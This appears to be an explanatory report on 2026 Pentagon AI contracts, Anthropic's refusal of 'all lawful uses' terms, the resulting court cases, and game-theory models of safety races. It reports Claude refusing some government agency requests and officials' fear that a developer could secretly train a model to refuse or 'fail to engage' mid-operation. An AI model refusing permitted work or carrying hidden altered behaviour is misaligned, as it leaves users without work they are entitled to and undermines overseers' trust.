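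The chain-of-command argument supports a ban on "kill switches" much better than it supports the "all lawful uses" term. If the Pentagon promises in a contract not to use a model for a certain purpose, its officers remain in command, because the Pentagon made the promise itself and can buy another model for that purpose.

The claim that existing limits are enough is stronger for statutes than for military policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress. Trump's memorandum ordered it to update the autonomous-weapons directive within 90 days. The Pentagon had already revised its targeting guidance in April, without announcing the change. The new guidance envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the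 loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

### What xAI, OpenAI and Google accepted

Anthropic refused the term, and on 27 February the government declared it a supply-chain risk, a finding meant to keep a supplier's products out of defence systems. The other three companies with prototype contracts all accepted some version of the term.

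xAI agreed on 23 February that the military could use its Grok models in classified systems for "all lawful uses". The reported terms include no further limits. xAI signed before the government had penalised any company for refusing, so its decision is better explained by a wish for the business, or by agreement with the policy, than by fear of a penalty.

OpenAI was negotiating wider terms weeks before the dispute with Anthropic peaked. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document, signed on 6 February, in which OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of its prototype contract. The Pentagon gave The Intercept what appeared to be that version. It would have required OpenAI to deliver "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work.

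OpenAI says that the phrase came from a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also denies that the phrase appears in any active contract. But The Intercept had requested only final documents, and a government lawyer confirmed that the document it received was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse. Outsiders cannot check what replaced the phrase because the Pentagon blacked out the whole passage under the same heading in the next version.

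On 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks had failed, OpenAI signed an agreement that opened the military's classified networks to its models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI published three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It relies heavily on technical controls to enforce them. Its models run only in the cloud and not on devices such as drones, it operates and updates its own filters, and its security-cleared staff take part in the work.

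Tillipman considers these controls perhaps the most meaningful protection in the deal, because they can stop a use as it happens. But she asks whether OpenAI's filters or the "all lawful uses" term would prevail if the filters blocked a lawful use. Altman told staff he hoped that the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". His remark suggests the controls will last only as long as the Pentagon tolerates them.

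Within days Altman conceded that the deal had been rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that he was amending it. The terms announced on 2 March state that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". They extend the ban to personal data that the Pentagon buys, and OpenAI said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, told The Intercept that he was "not confident in the language at all".

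In a set of national security principles on 8 July, OpenAI repeated the three red lines, backed legislation on the highest-risk military uses, and described its role as helping to "inform those decisions, not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hegseth's 180 days ended on the same date, but no public evidence connects the two.

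In its July principles, OpenAI promised "no use" of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language it published is weaker, forbidding the system to direct them independently only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The 2023 directive calls for appropriate human judgment, which may fall short of human control in a given case. OpenAI responds that a model running only in the cloud cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, so its promise depends more on where the model runs than on the wording.

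Google amended its existing contract on 27 April to offer its Gemini models on classified networks. CGTN (2026) summarised the terms reported by The Information. Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that critics therefore regard the limits as largely symbolic.

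Google seems to have conceded more on safety filters than OpenAI, which says it keeps full control of its own. The Pentagon may have needed Google less by April, since it already had agreements with xAI and OpenAI. The comparison is rough because Google's terms come from a leak, while OpenAI chose which of its terms to disclose.

A company that cannot restrict how the Pentagon uses its general-purpose models can still decline to build a particular weapon. Tom's Hardware reports that in February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

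On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. They included Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. Michael told CNBC that guardrails were "negotiable" and that the companies differed on them. Nvidia's deal refers to civil liberties and constitutional rights as well as applicable law, according to a source quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). The Pentagon's demand explains why lawful-use language spread to so many contracts within a few months, but the companies evidently had some room to bargain over other terms.

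### Protests by staff and users

Employees protested against both OpenAI's deal and Google's, but only OpenAI's terms changed. The open letter from staff at the two companies backed Anthropic's position, and tech workers urged Amazon and Microsoft to do the same, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. Tillipman reports that the user boycott of OpenAI helped to push Anthropic's Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. The letter and the boycott happened at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The surveillance amendment was also an easy concession for the Pentagon, which had said it had no plans for such surveillance. Altman did not concede the broader principle, telling a staff meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

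The Google employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai in April argued that classified work would hide harmful uses from the people who built the technology. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied in an internal memo the next day, and Google kept the contract. According to Value The Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, Walker wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments" since its earliest days, and that it shared the view that current AI is not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance.

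### Bought location data under each wording

A company's own ban on surveillance can rule out lawful uses that look like surveillance, while a limit that restates the law allows them. According to *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI*, the Pentagon wanted to analyse commercial bulk data on Americans, including their locations. The military may not surveil US citizens, but it may aggregate and analyse data that it buys.

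Suppose an Army security office buys a year of location records, without names, for 500,000 phones near a base. It asks a model to list every phone that passed the base more than 20 times and find the address where each of those phones stays overnight.

Under an "all lawful uses" term with no added restrictions, the Army's lawyers need only decide whether the law permits the purchase and the analysis. If they think it does, the work goes ahead.

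Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that Anthropic wanted an explicit ban on mass domestic surveillance that would apply even if the government considered the surveillance legal. Under that wording, it doesn't matter whether the purchase is lawful. The search almost certainly counts as mass surveillance, because it covers half a million people whom nobody suspects of anything. A search of 50 phones would be harder to classify, because "mass" has no fixed threshold.

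The first version of OpenAI's contract barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", as consistent with the laws it listed. The office could argue that information anyone can buy is not private and that a search following a written procedure is not unconstrained, so it would probably go ahead with the search.

The March amendment is much harder to get around. It prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The records contain no names, but an overnight address usually identifies someone. The office could claim that it was looking for foreign agents and tracked Americans only incidentally. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" leaves room for such arguments, and that the opening phrase "consistent with applicable laws" may let the Pentagon decide what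 the ban covers. But the reference to commercially acquired data would achieve little if every lawful purchase were exempt.

The result under Google's terms depends on whether "without appropriate human oversight and control" applies to surveillance as well as to weapons. If it does, an analyst's review of the list may satisfy the clause. If it applies only to weapons, the office should not run the search, but Google could not veto it if the government considered it lawful.

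These limits also respond differently to a change in the law. If Congress banned the purchase of location data, an "all lawful uses" contract would become stricter without anyone renegotiating it. If Congress or the Pentagon relaxed the rules, a limit that only restates them would relax too, unless the contract fixed the rules as they stood on a certain date. OpenAI says its contract does this, but the published language gives a version date only for the 2023 weapons directive. A ban in a company's own words would survive either change for as long as the company kept it.

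## Anthropic's refusal and the government's penalties

When the Pentagon asked its AI suppliers to accept "all lawful uses", Anthropic kept two bans in its own wording, and the government responded by trying to shut the company out of federal work. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuits revealed private emails, an internal risk memorandum and sworn declarations, so outsiders can follow this dispute more closely than most. Two courts have examined the evidence and disagree about why officials acted as they did.

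### How the talks narrowed to two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first leading developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, gives the fullest account of what followed. The Pentagon had given the company a top secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and had recorded no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

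Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had looser rules than the commercial product. Commercial Claude's safeguards can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity, while Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and launches a strike by itself. These two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model.

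In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the same two bans.

From 4 December to 4 March, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael argued over these bans and exchanged draft contract language by email. The emails came out in court at the end of June. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) describes the dispute as less about access to Claude than about who decides how the military uses such models.

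Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On autonomous weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where a mistake could have grave consequences. The weapons argument is technical, so Anthropic could drop that limit once its models improved. The surveillance argument rests mainly on gaps in the law, which better models would make more serious. Amodei wrote on 15 January that the proposals reflected what Anthropic knew about its models and did not second-guess the military's expertise. But the reasons were moral as well as technical, since Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

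Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "all lawful uses" principle. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

The two sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled abuses within democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars". These public statements later became central to the lawsuits.

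### The deadline and the designations

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

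Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", a ban that went far beyond defence work. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him the power to impose that ban.

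Agencies began to comply within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel "everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week.

The formal findings came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March under two statutes. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' work for the Pentagon. The two sides reached no deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

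### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's replies

The Pentagon's main worry is that Anthropic builds its own judgments into its product. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this argument in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which the Pentagon won in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. He noted that Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude on a written constitution that includes values such as individual privacy and political freedom. A company that can shape a model in these ways could also train it to refuse military work the company objects to.

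Michael went further in his memorandum, writing that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that a model does not change once the Pentagon installs it, and that the company cannot access it or shut it down. To change anything, the company must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before approving it.

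The government did not contest this evidence and changed its argument. Its lawyers told Lin that real-time access was not the "true concern", and that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it. Katsas raised this point when he heard the case in May, saying that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios.

This version of the argument is more plausible, because a refusal learned in training might appear only in a situation that the testers never tried. But the same is true of every supplier's model, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differs from the other suppliers mainly in having openly defended two limits, which a company planning secret sabotage would be unlikely to do. Hegseth had offered Anthropic a way out if it signed the contract, but signing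 would not have removed the risk of secret changes either.

The Pentagon also had examples of Claude refusing work. In 2025 Claude turned down some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic replied that the agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and that the company had worked with its partners to fix the problem. Lin found nothing to suggest malice, or that the agency was dissatisfied with the solution. Katsas wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once, so the Pentagon had reason to expect this to happen again.

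The most serious example was an Anthropic executive's question to a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation, from press reports that Anthropic put before the court, as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Michael complained that Anthropic had questioned a use its contract clearly permitted. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use, and Michael named no step the company had taken to stop it. The government's records do not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or its morality. Katsas considered it enough that the episode left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

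Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If his account is right, the complaint has some force, since a commander under attack has little time to wait for a supplier's consent. But the complaint applies only to uses the two limits forbid. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

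### Two statutes with different definitions

Hegseth used two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a risky supplier. The laws are similar, but their definitions differ on the points that mattered to the courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
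| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | national security systems | information technology that agencies buy |
| Where a supplier can sue | federal district court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Lin blocked it on 26 March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August | D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September, by 2 to 1 |

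Lin held that a supplier that states its terms openly is not an adversary under the older law. She read the definition as covering covert acts and hacking, and pointed out that Congress had passed the law out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. The law also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress which milder measures it considered, but Hegseth's letters did not discuss any.

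Anthropic made a similar argument about the 2018 law. It said that because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously", the word must also refer to hostile conduct. Katsas disagreed and took "manipulate" in the neutral sense of arranging, operating or controlling something. In that sense Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, which makes the risk a "certainty", as RedState reports. Katsas had no reason to doubt that the company acted with "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". This reading also let him say that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

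The problem with this reading is its breadth. Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI runs its own filters on the models it supplies to the Pentagon, and those filters would also count as manipulation under Katsas's definition. An official must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But if the definition covers nearly everyone, those judgments decide who is excluded, and courts usually defer to the Pentagon on them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe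 a different kind of threat.

Katsas answered such worries by saying that someone must weigh the risks of a new technology, and that in a republic this falls to the president and the defence secretary. He also found the Pentagon's fear reasonable on the facts. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as writing that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". Lin had found that Anthropic could not enforce its Pentagon usage policy by technical means. Both findings can be true if Lin meant the models already in use and Katsas meant those Anthropic had yet to train. But the evidence supports "able" much better than "willing", since neither the refusals at the health agency nor the question about the operation involved an attempt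 to enforce the two limits through training.

Judge Karen Henderson, a George H. W. Bush nominee, dissented from her two colleagues, both Trump nominees. At the May hearing, Axios reported, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". In her dissent she wrote that under the majority's reading a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She argued that Congress meant to protect government systems from dangers such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

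### When pressure becomes retaliation

The difference between the statutes explains why the courts disagreed about the definition of a risk, but not why they also disagreed about free speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars officials from punishing people for what they say, but it does not require the government to keep buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. The legal question is therefore whether the government acted because of the company's speech, and the courts decide this by asking whether it would have done the same without that speech.

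In Lin's court, a company must first show three things:

1. The Constitution protects what it said or did.
2. The government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking.
3. The speech was a substantial motive for the response.

The government can then defend itself by showing that it would have acted the same way without that motive, not just that it could have. Suppose a city cancels its contract with a caterer whose owner has criticised the mayor, and cites a failed hygiene inspection. If the city drops every caterer that fails, the criticism made no difference. If it kept two others that failed, the inspection could have justified the decision but probably did not cause it.

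Lin found that the government had failed this test. Her strongest evidence was Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". The government had said nothing about a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, though Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years. The penalties also went far beyond what was needed to guard against sabotage, because they covered agencies with no military role and private business unrelated to defence.

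Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao agreed that Anthropic's speech was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the speech and the exclusion, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In their view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Some of the evidence supports this view. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term, not the company's public statements, and Michael kept negotiating after Amodei had spoken out.

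The courts were partly answering different questions. Katsas asked whether officials had punished Anthropic for supporting more AI regulation, while Lin asked whether they had punished it for publicly criticising the Pentagon's demands, a narrower and more recent kind of speech. Lin also reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, as well as the formal designation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon contracts, which is much closer to what any customer might do after a failed negotiation.

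The most likely explanation combines the two accounts. Hegseth's ultimatum implies that Anthropic would have avoided the penalties by signing, so the refusal was a necessary cause. The public quarrel probably explains why he and Trump announced such broad penalties on social media before anyone had written the legal findings. If Anthropic had refused more quietly, it might have lost its Pentagon contract and little else. Amodei had proposed that outcome when he offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

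The courts also differed on whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the penalties took effect. Lin held that it should have, because an American company with large federal contracts has a right to answer such an accusation and the government had shown no emergency. A reply would have corrected errors like Michael's belief that Anthropic could switch off Claude remotely. Katsas accepted that the Pentagon needed to act quickly, as the war with Iran had begun within days. He held that prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough.

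### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either with the same three judges or with the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the company challenged the breadth of the majority's definition, the Pentagon's failure to give notice first, and the majority's treatment of the evidence of retaliation. The company also argued that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process.

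A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported the request, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines and former national security adviser Jake Sullivan. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that reaching a conclusion first and justifying it later is "the hallmark of pretext". They also warned that developers would avoid adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

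The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argues that the full court will probably grant this one because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

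Lin's ruling also remains in force. A day later, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to treat the surviving designation as an active requirement despite Lin's ruling, since the government needed to win under only one of the two statutes.

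### What the refusal cost

In the four weeks before Lin's injunction, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

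That estimate came from a company seeking an injunction and assumed that all the penalties would stand. Lin's injunction of 26 March suspended the broadest ones. Government lawyers had already narrowed their defence of the penalties. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records their statements that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon and could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for the Pentagon's security systems. These statements concerned only the designation that Lin later struck down.

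The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military supply during a war. Later events support their description of the harm. Government lawyers cited reports from April and June of Anthropic's growing revenue, and a rise in its valuation. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. But the other designation was in force throughout, so the growth suggests that exclusion from Pentagon work alone did limited damage. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, while still excluded from that work.

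It is less clear how many contracts the company lost. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers told Lin that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The upheld designation allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its own systems and to forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but it does not bar civilian agencies from buying Claude. Some contractors may have to find out where Claude appears in their Pentagon work, report it to the government and stop using it if the Pentagon tells them to.

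The phase-out was slower than the announcements suggested. After the March injunction, the administration reportedly let government employees and contractors continue to use Claude, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. Hegseth's order had required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, a period that covered the start of the war with Iran. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the government kept using Claude Gov after the designation. Fox News reported that the military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans make the final decisions. That statement is too general to show what Claude did. Still, the Pentagon was relying on Anthropic during a war while telling courts that the company might sabotage it, a contradiction that Anthropic stressed.

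Officials also continued to seek Anthropic's newest technology. In April the company announced a programme to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed several agencies on it. Ten days later Amodei held talks with senior White House officials that Lin's order describes as "productive and constructive". News reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos. Lin took this as further evidence that the government did not truly fear the company. It could also mean that one part of the government wanted the model enough to overlook another part's objections.

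### What happened to Anthropic's rules

Anthropic kept both limits after refusing to drop them in February, and in October it was still asking the D.C. Circuit to overturn the penalty for doing so. The penalties therefore did not achieve their stated aim of securing "full, unrestricted access" to Claude, though the Pentagon obtained similar access from other suppliers. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same week as its refusal, but the changes concerned its commitments about developing dangerous models and did not affect the two limits.

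Anthropic did loosen its other restrictions on military use. In 2024 its published exceptions for government customers still ruled out weapons design and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon's partners allowed offensive cyber operations, and RedState lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic has permitted. In the talks that began in autumn 2025, Anthropic offered to drop all its restrictions on military use except the two limits. Some of the earlier loosening may have had other causes, but the offer was a direct response to the Pentagon's demand, and Anthropic made it months before Hegseth threatened any penalty.

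Anthropic therefore conceded more in ordinary bargaining than it did under threat. But by February only the two limits it cared about most were left, so this doesn't show that threats are useless in general. A similar threat might have worked on a company that cared less about its rules or depended more on government contracts.

Lin thought the penalties were meant partly to make a public example of Anthropic, with other AI developers and defence contractors as the likely audience. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies said that the penalties discouraged open debate about the technology's dangers. There is less evidence that another developer changed its terms out of fear. The deals with xAI and OpenAI were under way before the penalties. Google agreed to its classified contract two months after the designation, so fear of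 similar treatment may have played a part, but the company had been seeking Pentagon work for years.

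## Competition between developers and the loosening of safety frameworks

On 24 February 2026, while still refusing to drop its two limits on military use, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) the commitment to stop training or releasing a model that it could not make safe enough. One of its main arguments was that rivals might carry on while it stopped. OpenAI had added a similar allowance for rivals' behaviour to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Both changes rest on the idea that one developer's caution achieves less when others are careless, which researchers had modelled mathematically more than ten years earlier.

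### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a contest between n teams to build the first powerful AI. The rules are simple:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, because precautions slow a team down.
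- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ is the importance of skill relative to skipping precautions. If µ is 10, a team gains only one point by dropping every precaution, while teams' capabilities may differ by as much as ten points.

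If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing to a rival, so the team gains εse/µ. It also loses ε/n, because it would have won one time in n anyway and its AI is now slightly more dangerous. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

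Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
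| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity and a greater role for skill always make the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Every race in the table is more dangerous when all capabilities are public. The leading team then sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. In this model, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows, and Anthropic later wrote much the same idea into its policy.

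These numbers are not forecasts. In the model, there is a single race with a single winner, precautions always slow a team down, and no customer or regulator punishes a careless team. But it shows that teams can make a disaster likely even when they all want to avoid one and none is reckless by temperament.

### A game between two companies

Real developers release models every few months and can see how their rivals behave, which changes the problem. In an invented example, two companies, Arden and Birk, each decide before every release whether to complete their full safety tests (strict) or skip most of them (loose). The table gives Arden's profit first and Birk's second.

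| | Birk strict | Birk loose |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden strict** | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| **Arden loose** | 13, 5 | 7, 7 |

If only one of two competing developers loosens its safety framework, it reaches the market early and takes its rival's customers. If both do, neither gains a lead, and incidents scare some customers away from both.

If Arden and Birk play only once, both will be loose. If Birk is strict, Arden earns 13 by being loose and 10 by being strict. If Birk is loose, Arden earns 7 by being loose and 5 by being strict. Arden therefore earns more by being loose whatever Birk does, and the same is true for Birk. They end up with 7 each, although both would prefer the 10 each they would earn if both were strict.

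A promise by Arden to be strict no matter what doesn't help, because Birk could then earn 13 in every round by being loose, while Arden earned 5. A conditional rule can work if the game continues. Suppose each company announces that it will stay strict as long as the other does, but will be loose for good once it sees the other skip its tests. A company that breaks this arrangement gains 3 in that round, earning 13 instead of 10, but loses 3 in every later round, earning 7 instead of 10. Staying strict is therefore at least as profitable if the company expects at least one more round on average, which is the case when the chance of another round is always at least 50 percent.

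The result depends on how quickly each company can see what the other does. If Birk notices Arden's looseness one round late, Arden collects the extra 3 twice, and strictness is then the better choice only if the chance of another round is at least 71 percent. The result also depends on whether the companies expect later rounds. A company that thinks the next model will settle the contest will be loose whatever it has announced. False alarms are also a danger, because a company that wrongly believes its rival has cheated will abandon its own tests and start the collapse itself.

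### Marginal-risk clauses

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax its safeguards because a rival has released a comparable system without them. The stated reason is that once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere, the developer's own safeguards prevent less harm and still drive away customers. The clause resembles the threat in the conditional rule, but its stated purpose is not to punish the rival.

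OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* contains the best-known clause of this kind. The framework tracks three types of capability (biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement) at two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards.

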